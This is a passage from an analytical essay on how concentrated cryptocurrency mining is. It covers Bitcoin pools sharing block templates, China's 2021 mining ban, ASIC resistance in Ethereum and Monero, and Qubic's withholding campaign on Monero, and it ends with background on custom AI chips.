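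AntPool and Poolin scored 99% for similarity in how they chose and ordered payments, and AntPool and BTC.com scored 98%. Two apparently independent pools running ordinary Bitcoin software scored 1%. Separate operators would be very unlikely to match this often across thousands of payments unless they shared a source.

Other links are weaker. Braiins and AntPool scored 32%, possibly because they built separate templates on connected computers. TFTC reported that one custodian controlled the reward addresses of at least nine pools, which together had 47% of the hash rate. But pools with the same custodian don't necessarily use the same template. Rewards from F2Pool and AntPool had ended up in the same transaction, yet their templates showed no similarity.

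In March 2025, AntPool and four smaller pools all sent out jobs for invalid blocks with the same kind of error. *Invalid mining jobs by AntPool & friends during forks* (b10c, 2025) attributes the error to a bug in AntPool's code. This adds to the evidence because independent programs would be unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time.

b10c groups AntPool with ten other names as "AntPool & friends", and estimates that the group had about 40% of the hash rate in the first half of 2024. Treating the group as one pool changes the count:

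| | Second half of 2024 | Early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AntPool alone | 19.5% | 21.0% |
| AntPool group | 30.8% | 31.8% |
| HHI, all pools separate | 1,990 | 1,620 |
| HHI, group merged | 2,530 | 2,150 |
| Fewest pools with over half, separate | 2 | 3 |
| Fewest pools with over half, merged | 2 | 2 |

With the merger, the 2026 HHI moves back above the 1,800 mark for a highly concentrated market. The AntPool group also overtakes Foundry.

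The October column uses b10c's list from April 2025, and the group's membership may have changed since. b10c still used the group's name in August 2026, when two competing blocks briefly split the network. But in *SpiderPool mines two blocks at same height 963853*, b10c (2026) noted that the group's pools did not all build on the same block, and suspected that Poolin was getting its template from a different computer than AntPool. No one has proved that a single company controls the group, so the merged figures are closer to an upper estimate for these pools.

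### How easily miners can leave

The usual reassurance about misbehaving pools is that members can leave almost at once, because switching only takes a new server address in each machine's settings. Cambridge adds that competition for members keeps operators honest.

Members can leave a pool that misbehaves, but they first have to notice the misbehaviour. b10c estimates that a pool with 40% of the hash rate has about a 50% chance of out-competing all the others over six blocks. Six blocks normally take an hour, and members may not learn that their pool has attacked the network until afterwards. The threat of members leaving can still deter an operator that wants to stay in business.

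The threat of miners leaving a pool is less of a deterrent against transaction filtering, in which a pool leaves out valid payments because of who sent them. In May 2021 Marathon Digital, now MARA, launched a pool that excluded payments from addresses on the US Treasury's sanctions list, according to Spark's *Block Template Construction*. Marathon dropped the policy within weeks after public criticism. The pool was private, so it had no outside members who could have left in protest.

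F2Pool has outside members. In January 2025, b10c examined fifteen payments from sanctioned addresses that were missing from blocks where they would normally have appeared, and concluded that F2Pool might have resumed filtering. The payments went through in the following blocks. F2Pool's share has since grown from 9.4% to 16.4%, so if it was filtering, it evidently didn't lose enough members over it to stop growing.

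Pool members had little financial reason to object. In October 2026, fees made up less than 1% of the reward for a typical block, so leaving out a few of its thousands of payments cost almost nothing. Under FPPS, the operator bears that small loss instead of the members.

A single pool also does little harm by filtering payments. If pools with a fraction *s* of the hash rate ignore a payment, it waits an average of 10 ÷ (1 − *s*) minutes. That is about 11 minutes when *s* is 10%, 20 minutes at 50% and 100 minutes at 90%. To block the payment entirely, pools with a majority of the hash rate would have to reject other miners' blocks that contain it. This would be much easier to see than ignoring the payment, and would probably cause far more members to leave.

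A miner who leaves AntPool for a pool that copies its block template still helps build the same blocks. A miner who needs steady income must find a pool with enough reserves to provide it, which rules out many small pools. Large farms have more choice, and b10c thinks some American companies could leave Foundry and mine alone.

Miners can't move money held by a pool operator as quickly as they can move their hash rate. Poolin suspended withdrawals from its wallet in 2022 and gave users certificates for what it owed them. Wu Blockchain reports that when Poolin filed for bankruptcy protection in 2026, those certificates made up about $164 million of its $173 million in debts.

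### Letting miners build their own blocks

Two systems now let members choose the payments themselves, so they can avoid a pool's filtering without leaving it.

Braiins, a mining company that also runs a pool, began designing Stratum V2 with other developers in 2019. The protocol encrypts the connection between machine and pool, lets the machine check that it has reached the right server, and uses less data than V1. An optional part called Job Declaration lets a miner propose its own block template and still share rewards through the pool.

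Pools have been slow to adopt Stratum V2. Its main open-source version reached 1.0 only in March 2024, according to 21 Milioni di Chiacchiere's *È arrivata l'ora di passare a Stratum V2* (2026), an Italian community article. In May 2026 Foundry, AntPool, F2Pool and others joined the group that maintains the protocol, though joining did not oblige them to use it. ForkLog put the new members' combined share of the hash rate at 75% or more. Spark's *Bitcoin Hashrate Distribution* found only two pools running V2 in production in mid-2026, Braiins and the newcomer DMND.

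In June, the miner GoMining found a block on DMND using a template it had built itself. In November, MARA mined several blocks with Stratum V2, and Foundry said it was starting tests with customers. MARA's blocks are little evidence of any change in pool power, because MARA runs its own pool and already chose their contents. A pool can also adopt V2's encryption without offering Job Declaration, in which case the operator still builds every block.

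Security concerns may persuade miners to adopt V2 where arguments for decentralisation have not. In November 2026 an attacker rerouted internet traffic and impersonated pools to machines on unencrypted V1 connections. The machines kept hashing, but the work went to the attacker. Braiins' *SECURITY ALERT* reported episodes on 20 November that affected between 1,050 and 1,600 mining sites and up to 1.9 EH/s, about 0.2% of the network. It also reported that the vast majority of hash rate still used V1. Braiins sells V2 services, so it has an interest in raising the alarm, but even in the V2 group, most pools were still testing it.

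The other system, DATUM, comes from a pool called OCEAN. The miner runs a full copy of the Bitcoin software and a small program that passes work to the machines. That program uses Stratum V1, so old machines need no new firmware. The miner builds the template and publishes any block it finds, while OCEAN only counts shares and never receives the full list of payments. OCEAN charges members who use DATUM a lower fee.

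Fixed payments are awkward to combine with either system, because an FPPS pool has promised to pay for a member's shares even if the member chooses transactions with low fees or builds an invalid block. The operator can check members' templates or pay less for poor ones, but building every block itself is simpler.

OCEAN's share rose from 0.6% in the second half of 2024 to 2.9% in early October 2026, though the later figure is based on only 29 blocks. In 2024 OCEAN also offered its members four ready-made templates, so some miners may still be leaving the choice to the operator, even at the pool most committed to having miners build their own.

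## China's 2021 mining ban

A miner can leave a pool within minutes, but the mining machines are physically located in a country and usually draw power from a grid that its government can control. In September 2019, about three-quarters of Bitcoin's hash rate was in China. The Chinese government set out to end mining there in 2021, which tested whether a state can stop an activity run by large operators that need huge amounts of electricity.

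### From May to September 2021

China had tried milder measures before the ban. According to *The Looming Threat of China* (2018), the central bank told local regulators in early 2018 to end preferential treatment for miners, and soon afterwards to scale mining down through rules on power, land, tax and the environment. These measures had little visible effect on China's lead. The electricity needed to mine one bitcoin cost about a third less in China than in the United States at the time, and China still had 75.5% of the hash rate in September 2019.

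By April 2021 China's share had fallen to 46%, as Rauchs (2021) reported for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research centre at Cambridge Judge Business School. The American share had risen from 4.1% to 16.8% and Kazakhstan's from 1.4% to 8.2%. Mining was therefore already spreading to other countries when the government acted:

- On 21 May a State Council committee chaired by Vice-Premier Liu He called on officials to "combat mining and trading of bitcoin". In the official summary, gov.cn's *Vice-premier calls on preventing financial risks* (2021), this is a single clause in a long statement on financial policy.
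- Within a week, one region had proposed tough penalties for mining companies, shortly after opening a platform where the public could report them, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 27 May 2021* (2021).
- By the end of June, Sichuan had named 26 suspected mining projects and said it would shut down any that it confirmed. China Daily's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (2021) notes that Qinghai, Yunnan and Inner Mongolia had acted earlier.
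- On 24 September the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, published a nationwide notice. It prohibited new mining projects and barred power companies from supplying miners, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021).

The notice cited energy use and carbon emissions. Fortune's *What helped spur China's crypto crackdown?* (2021) reported a more specific concern, that demand from mining farms was encouraging illegal and dangerous coal extraction. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023) points out that the government was also tightening its control over electronic payments at the time.

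Most of the large sites had closed months before the September notice. The notice mainly made it harder for them to reopen. It also made preventing new mining projects a criterion for judging how well governments save energy, which gave local officials their own reason to enforce the ban.

### How far the hash rate fell

Anyone can estimate the network's hash rate from the difficulty and how fast blocks arrive. The estimate doesn't depend on where miners are or whether they hide, so it is the best evidence that machines really stopped. Ovezik and colleagues report a fall from 197 to 68 EH/s in one month. The Cambridge centre's *Bitcoin mining – an (un)surprising resurgence?* (2022) puts the low at 57.47 EH/s on 27 June, 37 days after Liu's committee met.

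The figures of 197 and 57 EH/s are probably short-term extremes, since luck typically moves a one-day estimate by about a tenth. They imply a fall of 71%, far more than China's measured share of the network. Dividing the American hash rate by the American share in Cambridge's data gives monthly network averages of 149 EH/s in January 2021, 120 in June and 121 in August. *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (2025) estimates from the drop in total hash rate that the ban affected 51% of Bitcoin's computing power. About half seems more realistic than 71%.

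The network kept running, though more slowly at first. Suppose half of the hash rate disappears just after a difficulty reset:

1. Blocks take 20 minutes instead of ten, and the next 2,016 blocks take four weeks instead of two.
2. A miner who had 1% of the old network now has 2% of the new one. But there are only half as many blocks, so the miner's daily income in bitcoins stays the same.
3. The difficulty then halves and blocks arrive every ten minutes again. The miner now gets 2% of the full reward, twice as much as before, without buying anything.

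The doubled income also makes it worth running machines that use up to twice as much electricity per hash. A ban in one country therefore gives miners elsewhere a reason to expand. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) uses this mechanism to argue that the global hash rate should eventually recover from a national ban, unless the ban permanently lowers the price of bitcoin. A shortage of new machines could delay the recovery, but in 2021 many used machines suddenly came up for sale.

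The hash rate had recovered to 193.64 EH/s by 21 December, just under six months after its low, and reached a record 248.11 EH/s in February 2022.

### How Cambridge located the miners

The blockchain doesn't record where a block was mined, but a pool can see the internet address from which each machine connects, which usually indicates a country. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, each participating pool added up its members' hash rate by country and sent the centre only the totals. To map the whole network, the centre combined these totals and assumed that the rest of the network had the same distribution.

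The first pools to take part were BTC.com, Poolin and ViaBTC, and the American pool Foundry joined in early 2021. Together they had between 32% and 38% of the hash rate. Most had been based in China, so the sample may have contained too many Chinese miners, though these pools also had many foreign members.

Extrapolating from the sample can greatly change an individual country's estimated share. In September 2021, when the sample covered about 38% of the network, Cambridge put China's share at 22.3%. If every miner in China had belonged to one of the sampled pools, the true share would have been about 8.5%. That case is extreme, but it is consistent with the map's data.

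A bigger problem is that miners can hide their location by connecting through a virtual private network (VPN) or another proxy, so that the pool sees the proxy's location instead. Germany appeared to have 3.1% of the hash rate and Ireland 2.0%, although Cambridge knew of no significant mining in either. Miners normally have a reason to use a nearby server, because a delay in sending a block can cost them the reward. But they will accept a small loss of income to hide when the alternative is having their machines shut down.

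China's reported hash rate was zero in July and August 2021, then 30.47 EH/s in September. Nobody could have found or built hidden sites for that many machines in a month, so Cambridge concluded that many miners had probably kept operating in secret behind foreign proxies and later switched to Chinese ones. Alexander Neumueller, who led the Cambridge project, said it was unclear how many had shut down, according to The Block's *New data confirm that many Bitcoin miners kept operating in China*.

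At least 15 EH/s of the hash rate that Cambridge's figures placed outside China in August was probably in China. The figures showed the whole network, 121 EH/s, outside China that month. In September the network grew to about 137 EH/s, but the part outside China fell to 106. Foreign miners had little reason to switch off 15 EH/s while mining was so profitable. This is a rough estimate because the sample also changed slightly around that time.

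Cambridge's *Bitcoin Mining Map* ends in January 2022. Cambridge depended on pools to send data voluntarily, and on the map's page it promises updates only "subject to data availability". ViaBTC's data was already missing for the last two months. A loss of pool data is therefore the most likely reason the updates stopped, but Cambridge Judge Business School gave no reason in its 2025 report, where it only called the map outdated.

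### Where the machines went

The United States gained the most. Its reported hash rate rose from 26 EH/s in June 2021 to 43 in August and 71 in January 2022. Mathis (2021) reported in *U.S. leapfrogs China to become the world's #1 Bitcoin miner* that the American share had more than doubled since April 2021. Georgia, Texas and Kentucky together had just over half of American mining at the end of 2021. Cambridge suggested cheap electricity, space at hosting sites and favourable laws as possible reasons.

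Some of this growth came from new machines delivered straight from the factory, which the map can't distinguish from machines relocated from China. The August figures may also include Chinese miners using American proxies. By January, many miners in China were again connecting from Chinese addresses, so the later figure is more reliable.

Evidence of relocation is more direct for Kazakhstan, where companies had mined on an industrial scale since 2017. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* describes trucks full of machines crossing the border from China. Owners looking for somewhere to put their machines called most mining companies in the country, even very small ones. Other owners sold their machines. Arman, who runs a company in Astana that imports and resells mining machines, saw the trade boom, and it also boomed on Telegram channels for local miners.

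Kazakhstan had 18.1% of the world's hash rate by August 2021, but its grid couldn't meet the new demand. Repeated power cuts late that year and a week-long internet shutdown in January 2022 forced miners to stop. The government raised taxes on mining and began to crack down on unregistered miners. By mid-2026 Kazakhstan's hash rate was about 15 EH/s, less than in August 2021, even though the world's hash rate had grown nearly eightfold.

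Russia's reported hash rate fell from 13.6 EH/s in August 2021 to 8.7 EH/s in January 2022, although its plentiful energy and border with China made it seem an obvious destination for miners. Cambridge suggested that miners feared a Russian ban, which the central bank was calling for. Some of the August hash rate may also have belonged to Chinese miners using Russian proxies. Russia later became a major mining country, and by 2026 it was second only to the United States.

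### Why mining could move so quickly

Before the ban, many Chinese miners moved their machines each year from Xinjiang, where most power came from coal, to Sichuan for the rainy season, when hydropower was cheap. Rauchs reports that during 2020 Sichuan's share of China's hash rate rose from 14.9% to 61.1%, while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1% to 9.6%. After the ban, the same machines had to travel further and cross a border, but their owners already knew how to pack, ship and reinstall them.

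Mining machines also work independently. Each makes its own guesses and needs only a slow internet connection to receive jobs and report results. An owner with 30,000 machines can split them between ten sites in five countries without losing any hash rate. Splitting up AI chips that are training one model would be much harder, because they must constantly exchange data.

Owners who didn't want to move could sell their machines, because a Bitcoin machine does the same job for anyone with electricity. It has no local customers and holds no data that must stay in one place. Buyers abroad had strong reason to want used machines that summer, since each machine was earning more than before and new ones were scarce.

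All of this would have been much less useful if other governments had also banned mining. Kazakhstan's experience suggests that a country can stop welcoming miners soon after they arrive, but miners need only a few countries to accept them at any time. More recently they have expanded in Paraguay and Ethiopia, which both have cheap hydropower.

China also remained the centre of machine production, so the ban changed where miners ran the machines much more than who made them. Ovezik and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the four companies that made most mining hardware were all based in China.

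The ban also did not necessarily reduce pollution worldwide. Cambridge cites research by de Vries and colleagues suggesting that Bitcoin's environmental footprint got worse afterwards. China could stop supplying electricity to mining farms, but it had no control over what powered the machines in other countries.

### Mining in China after the ban

Small sites were much harder to close than large ones. An industry insider who hosts mining operations in Europe and the United States told the South China Morning Post that miners in China used VPNs and avoided drawing too much power in one place, so that the electricity company would not notice anything unusual (*China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year*). Others used power from outside the public grid.

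The authorities kept adding controls. In November 2021 the NDRC said it would focus on industrial-scale mining and on mining by state-owned organisations (Ouyang, 2021, *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway*). In 2022 the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization ordered data-centre operators to check their sites, stop any mining by themselves or their customers, and sign a pledge not to take part. Operators that broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and penalties on their public credit record.

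The newest estimates of where miners are come from Hashrate Index, which belongs to the mining company Luxor. Luxor runs a pool, sells firmware and trades machines, so it sees parts of the industry that outsiders can't. Bitcoinist (2026) reported the index's spring figures, and *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) gave its third-quarter figures, which use data from June.

| Date | China | United States | Russia | Kazakhstan | Source |
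|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | 4.1% | – | 1.4% | Rauchs |
| April 2021 | 46% | 16.8% | 6.8% | 8.2% | Rauchs |
| August 2021 | 0% reported | 35.4% | 11.2% | 18.1% | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 37.8% | 4.7% | 13.2% | Cambridge |
| Spring 2026 | 12.0% | 37.4% | 16.9% | about 1.8% | Bitcoinist, Philpot |
| June 2026 | 12.2% | 36.7% | 17.2% | about 1.6% | Philpot |

China's 12.2% share amounts to about 115 EH/s. Before the ban, its 46% share would have been at most 91 EH/s, based on the highest network figure of 197 EH/s. If the new estimate is right, miners in China now make more guesses per second than they did when mining was legal, though probably with less electricity because machines have become more efficient.

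That should cast some doubt on the estimate. At the 2024 average of 28.2 J/TH, 115 EH/s needs about 3.2 GW, as much as 32 farms of 100 MW. Miners would probably struggle to hide that much demand in small sites, so either some officials tolerate larger sites or the estimate is too high. Cambridge's 2025 report mentions conflicting accounts, some of which describe little remaining activity.

Enforcement still seems to affect China's total hash rate. TheMinerMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) reported rumours of police raids in Xinjiang that October, when China had about 145 EH/s. ForkLog reports further raids in December. By early 2026 China's hash rate had dropped to 125 EH/s, although the world's had grown slightly. The later decline to 115 EH/s is weaker evidence, because low bitcoin prices were driving miners out of business everywhere and the United States lost a larger fraction of its hash rate.

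Mining is far less concentrated by country than it was in 2019. China's share alone gave an HHI of at least 5,700 that year, and its government could have shut down most of the network. By June 2026 the HHI had fallen to about 1,860, and it took the two largest countries together to reach half of all mining. A local shock would now matter most in the United States. Bitcoinist reports that the global hash rate fell noticeably in 2026 when a snowstorm led American miners to switch off machines.

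## Ethereum and Monero, which resisted mining ASICs

The developers of Ethereum and Monero both chose mining puzzles meant to keep ordinary chips competitive. People mined Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, mostly on graphics cards until it stopped using mining in September 2022. Monero is a much smaller coin that hides who pays whom, and its miners have mainly used CPUs since late 2019. If mining becomes concentrated because of specialised chips, control over these two coins should have been more widely spread than control over Bitcoin, but the evidence suggests otherwise, at least for mining pools.

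### How Ethash limited ASICs

SHA-256 suits an ASIC because it applies the same fixed operations to every input and needs little memory, as Trail of Bits' *State of the Art Proof-of-Work* (2019) explains. Ethereum's puzzle, Ethash, made memory the bottleneck instead. Each guess had to read 64 pieces of data, of 128 bytes each, from unpredictable places in a table too large to fit on a processor. The table started at about one gigabyte and grew every few days. A graphics card whose memory delivers 256 gigabytes a second could therefore make at most

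*256,000,000,000 ÷ (64 × 128) ≈ 31 million guesses a second*

however fast its circuits were. An ASIC maker had to use similar memory, so most of the usual gain from specialisation disappeared.

Specialised chips still offered some gain. In *ASICs and Mining Centralization* (DSHR's Blog, 2018), an early member of Nvidia's team recalls that programmable graphics chips spent part of their memory bandwidth fetching their own instructions, while a fixed-function chip could use all of it for graphics.

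Bitmain released an Ethash mining machine, the Antminer E3, in 2018. According to Gerard, Ethereum's developers did nothing to block it because it was not significantly more power-efficient than graphics cards. The developers were also planning to replace mining with proof of stake, in which owners of the currency add the blocks. That change would remove the main use for an Ethash ASIC, which may have discouraged chip makers as much as the puzzle did.

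### Ethereum's largest miners

In *Decentralization in Bitcoin and Ethereum Networks*, Gencer, Basu and colleagues (2018) counted the blocks each miner found on each network, week by week, for about ten months from July 2016. They identified miners by the names in their blocks and merged names that belonged to the same operator. They counted a pool as one miner because its members worked together to find blocks.

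| | Bitcoin | Ethereum |
|---|---|---|
| Largest miner's share in any week | never above 21% | never below 21% |
| Average share of the largest few | top four: over 53% | top three: 61% |
| Miners that held 90% | 16 | 11 |
| HHI | about 950 | about 1,490 |

The HHIs in the last row are sums of squared miner shares, calculated from two curves in the paper. On average, the miner ranked *x* had a share of about 0.21 × e^(−0.19x) on Bitcoin and 0.35 × e^(−0.30x) on Ethereum.

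David Vorick, who led the development of Sia, a storage network with its own coin, found a similar gap in 2017. According to his figures, quoted on DSHR's Blog, three pools had more than 60% of Ethereum's hash rate, while Bitcoin's five largest had about 51%.

Ethereum's miners needed pools less, which makes the result more surprising. Ethereum produced a block about every 16 seconds, or 5,300 a day compared with Bitcoin's 144. A miner with the same share of either network would find 37 times as many blocks on Ethereum, and its income would vary about a sixth as much. But Gencer and colleagues suggest that fast blocks may also have helped concentrate mining. Two miners were more likely to find blocks at nearly the same time, and typically 6–10% of a day's blocks ended up outside Ethereum's main chain, compared with less than 1% for Bitcoin. A large pool can start building on its own new block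 immediately, while other miners wait to receive it.

The comparison also favours Bitcoin because the study period ended in May 2017, just when Bitcoin's pools were at their least concentrated. Their HHI reached 1,990 in late 2024, well above the 1,490 for Ethereum in the study. The figures therefore show that GPU mining did not prevent concentrated pools, but they hardly show that it increased concentration. They also leave out Ethereum's last five years of mining.

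They also don't show who owned the graphics cards. Vorick tried to find out how much of Ethereum's hash rate came from ordinary users and how much from data centres, but the data centres' operators were not eager to talk. He did know of very large farms, whose costs were much lower than a home GPU owner's.

### Monero's missing hash rate

Monero's first puzzle, CryptoNight, also relied on memory, but only a moderate amount, which a designer could fit on the chip. In February 2018, *PoW change and key reuse* (dEBRYUNE and dnaleor, 2018) announced that Monero's developers planned to alter CryptoNight slightly at every scheduled update, twice a year. People mining with CPUs and GPUs would only have to install new software. The network would reject blocks from existing ASICs, because an ASIC's circuits can't be changed.

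Several companies, including Bitmain, advertised CryptoNight ASICs in the following weeks. Before the first change took effect on 6 April, HackerNoon published a way to test whether such machines were already mining in secret. If all the hash rate came from CPUs and GPUs, it might dip for a few days while their owners updated, then recover. Any hash rate from ASICs would be lost for months, because their makers would need new chips, and other coins that still used the old puzzle should gain hash rate.

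Monero's hash rate fell by more than half at once. CryptoGlobe (2018) put the drop at over 80%, but noted that some miners might not have updated yet and that botnets (networks of hijacked computers) might account for part of it. LBRY's *Forking for ASIC Resistance* likewise argues that Monero's supporters may have underestimated how much hash rate ordinary hardware could produce.

The growth in hash rate before the change is poor evidence that miners were using ASICs. The hash rate rose about twelvefold in the year to February 2018, from 60 million to 750 million guesses a second, but the price of a coin rose about fortyfold at its peak, enough to attract a great many graphics cards. The sudden loss of hash rate is much better evidence, though a slow update by a large botnet could have produced some of it. Bitmain rated its Antminer X3 at 220,000 guesses a second, so only about 1,700 of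 them could have supplied half of the February hash rate.

A later episode makes it more likely that hidden ASICs were mining Monero. Monero changed its puzzle again in October 2018. Some months later, HackerNoon reported that the hash rate was rising even though mining was becoming less profitable, which is hard to explain if the new miners were paying ordinary GPU costs. When Monero next changed its puzzle, in March 2019, the hash rate fell by 83%, from 1.3 billion guesses a second to 210 million, according to CryptoGlobe (2019). ASICs had apparently returned within about five months of the October change.

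One Monero contributor told CoinDesk that makers needed perhaps a month to design a new chip and get it into production. Vorick's 2019 talk, *ASIC design for mining*, suggests a longer delay, with as little as two weeks to adjust an existing design and then 75 to 100 days at the foundry for a 16 nm chip. That would still leave two or three months before the next change.

In the spring of 2018, Monero miners earned roughly 3,500 coins a day, worth about $700,000 at $200 each. A group with half of the hash rate would have earned $350,000 a day before electricity costs. Vorick puts the cost of masks and getting started with a foundry at $3–5 million for a 14 or 16 nm chip. The group would have recovered that in about two weeks.

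Diego Salazar, another contributor, told CoinDesk that regular changes had the further drawback of moving centralisation to the developers, because everyone had to trust them to keep rewriting the rules. In late 2019 Monero adopted a puzzle that its developers hoped they would not have to keep changing.

### RandomX

The new puzzle, RandomX, makes the miner's chip run a different series of eight random programs for every guess, and the result of each program determines the next. A chip that could handle only some kinds of instruction would almost always get stuck before finishing the series. The programs use integer and floating-point arithmetic, branch depending on earlier results, and read from a table of about two gigabytes. CPU makers have spent decades making chips good at this kind of work.

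RandomX was designed so that anyone who wanted to build an ASIC for it would basically have to rebuild an entire CPU (FXStreet, 2019). Such a chip can leave out the parts of a CPU that RandomX never uses, but it can't fill the space with thousands of tiny circuits, as a Bitcoin ASIC does.

Bitmain eventually sold two machines for RandomX, the Antminer X5 and X9. CoinPro reports that they can still mine Monero but that their performance is "no longer excessively high", which implies that they once had a larger advantage. RandomX didn't stop companies from building specialised machines, but it seems to have resisted them much better than CryptoNight did.

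### The case against resistance

Vorick argued in "The State of Cryptocurrency Mining" (2018) that custom hardware can beat general-purpose hardware at any mining puzzle. His sources told him that secret ASICs had mined Monero since early 2017 and made up more than half of its hash rate for almost a year. He wrote that the profits gave the group responsible more than enough money to try the same with other coins.

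The April 2018 rule change supports his claim about how large the secret share was by then, but not his claim about how long the secret mining had lasted. He also told Unchained that several groups had been secretly mining Monero, but could not reveal how he knew. He had a commercial interest too, because he ran Obelisk, a company that made mining ASICs.

His argument doesn't depend entirely on those sources. A maker that openly sold a Monero ASIC could expect the developers to make it useless within months, while one that kept its machine secret could go on mining. Monero's policy therefore encouraged secrecy, whereas the first Bitcoin ASIC makers advertised their machines before building them.

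dEBRYUNE and dnaleor conceded that ASICs might be inevitable, but they wanted any transition to be as egalitarian as possible. Their case for delay rested partly on politics. A government could force the few companies that make ASICs to add a remote "kill-switch", or require a licence to own one. It could hardly license every computer. They also argued that large miners would face more competition from people who mined for fun, from websites that used their visitors' processors, and from botnets, whose operators pay almost nothing for electricity. Botnets are a doubtful ally, though, because one person may control thousands of hijacked machines.

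Sia's experience suggests that a small coin can also run into trouble if it accepts ASICs. Sia's developers chose ASICs deliberately, but while Obelisk was still working on its machine, Bitmain surprised the company with a rival, the A3. Vorick estimated that Bitmain spent less than $10 million to bring the A3 to market and took more than $20 million in orders within eight minutes. He suspected that Bitmain then sold so many that its customers could never have earned back what they paid, even with free electricity.

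In the 2019 talk, Vorick expected competition between ASIC makers to prevent one from dominating only for coins that pay miners more than about $1 billion a year. Monero now pays 0.6 new coins per block, worth about $46 million a year at the October 2025 price. By his reasoning, Monero would probably have ended up with one dominant supplier if it had allowed ASICs. His threshold looks too low, because Bitcoin miners earn about $14 billion a year and Bitmain still makes most of their machines.

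Vorick also predicted that regular rule changes would keep ASICs away for another year or two at most, and that no puzzle could do so permanently. The X5 and X9 support the second prediction, but the size of an ASIC's advantage matters more than whether one exists. He expected ASICs to be only 3 to 30 times better on ProgPoW, a more varied puzzle that some people wanted Ethereum to adopt, compared with a thousand times or more for Bitcoin. Someone using a CPU can compete with a machine that is twice as efficient by paying half as much for electricity, but no electricity discount can make up for a thousandfold difference.

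### Qubic's claim to a majority

Because Monero can be mined on general-purpose chips, machines used for other work can be switched to mining it. In 2025 Qubic, a blockchain project that directs its miners' machines to outside tasks, set them to mining Monero. It sold the coins to pay its miners bonuses and to buy back and destroy some of its own tokens. In August it announced a "51% takeover", and The Defiant's *Qubic Overtakes Monero's Hash Rate in Live "51% Takeover Demo"* celebrated the event as historic.

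Lee and Kim (2025) checked the claim in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*. Monero's blocks don't name the pool that found them, so Lee and Kim looked for patterns that Qubic's software left in a spare field of each block. They compared the results with records that Monero users had collected from Qubic's network. Of the 13,000 blocks they first attributed to Qubic, 12,989 were in those records. Qubic also published keys each week that let outsiders confirm which rewards it had received.

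Qubic's share of Monero mining averaged 23.4% between August and mid-October. It came close to 50% or briefly exceeded it in a few single hours, but never reached 51% over a day or a week. Luck could have produced some of these peaks, because Monero adds only about 30 blocks an hour. A miner with a steady 35% share, about what Qubic had in several of its most active periods, would find more than half of an hour's blocks in roughly one hour out of 33.

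Qubic also temporarily withheld some blocks, the strategy that can be profitable with at least 25% of the hash rate. That threshold rises to a third if no other miners build on the withheld block in a tie. Lee and Kim estimate that almost no other miners built on Qubic's blocks in ties, probably because the blocks reached them late. During ten periods of sustained withholding, Qubic had about 28.3% of the hash rate but only 25.8% of the accepted blocks.

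Withholding blocks can also increase a miner's later earnings, because it slows the chain and so lowers the difficulty. Qubic gained the equivalent of about 460 blocks this way, but over the ten periods and the gaps that followed them, it still earned 4.0% fewer blocks (11,045) than it could have expected from honest mining.

Other miners lost blocks too. By the study's counts, about 4% of their blocks ended up outside the main chain, compared with 9% of Qubic's. When Qubic was less active, the network almost never discarded more than one block in a row, but during the campaign it often discarded several. This raised the risk that a payment a merchant had accepted after one or two blocks would be reversed.

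Some Monero users tried to disrupt the strategy by reconstructing Qubic's secret blocks from its network traffic and publishing them early. Qubic responded by encrypting messages and withholding part of each block's contents, and came to rely more on a small set of computers to hand out work. Monero's price fell only 1% over the period, while Qubic's token lost 43%, so if the campaign was meant to raise the token's value, it had failed by the end of that period.

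Zawy (2025), in *Qubic attack on Monero*, calls the episode a costly advertising gimmick, but concludes from it that proof of work is secure only if miners can't use their hardware profitably elsewhere. The owner of a Bitcoin ASIC loses a large investment if Bitcoin fails, while a CPU owner can switch to other work. Riccardo Spagni, Monero's lead maintainer, had accepted a related risk in 2018, when he said the network might be less secure without ASICs (CryptoGlobe, 2018).

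Monero's small size probably mattered at least as much as the chips used to mine it. DL News quotes an analyst who thinks Monero's payments to miners are just low enough to invite such attempts. In October 2025, Monero's miners together earned about $127,000 a day in new coins. Paying half of them a 10% bonus would have cost about $6,300 a day. The same bonus for half of Bitcoin's miners would cost almost $2 million a day at Bitcoin's October 2026 price.

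### Which layers changed

ASIC resistance most clearly changed the relationship between miners and chip designers. It did not greatly increase the number of designers, since AMD and Nvidia designed the chips in nearly all the graphics cards used for mining, and a market with two suppliers has an HHI of at least 5,000. But both companies earned most of their money from other customers and sold the same products in ordinary shops. Unlike an ASIC maker, they could not easily keep the best chips for their own mining, and no change to one coin's rules would have ruined them. Both kinds of chip came from much the same foundries. Vorick named TSMC and Samsung as the only two that mattered for mining ASICs, and both have also made Nvidia's graphics chips.

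Ownership of the machines may have spread more widely, since anyone with a suitable computer could mine, but nobody has counted the owners on either network. The pool figures for Ethereum show no similar spread. Small miners still joined pools because they wanted a steady income, whatever chip they used. On Monero, Qubic gathered almost a quarter of the hash rate without designing a chip.

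## Custom AI chips and the owners of AI compute

Nvidia, which sold many of the graphics cards used to mine Ethereum, now supplies most of the world's AI chips. Some of its largest customers have begun to use chips designed for neural networks instead. Google has used its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) since 2015, Amazon has its Trainium chips, and OpenAI expects to deploy its own chip by the end of 2026. These chips are much less specialised than mining ASICs, and the companies that pay for them are far richer than the hobbyists who financed the first mining chips.

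### A chip for matrix arithmetic

A neural network turns an input into an output by multiplying it by large tables of numbers, called matrices. Developers train the network on examples to find good values for those numbers, then use the trained network to answer requests, which is called inference. Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, repeated an enormous number of times.

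Google's first TPU did its multiplications in a grid of small multipliers that filled a quarter of the chip. Each cell of the grid multiplies, adds and passes its result to a neighbour, so the chip doesn't have to fetch data from memory for every step. Xie and colleagues report that the TPU performed 92 trillion operations a second at 700 million clock cycles a second. That is about 65,000 multiplications and as many additions per cycle.

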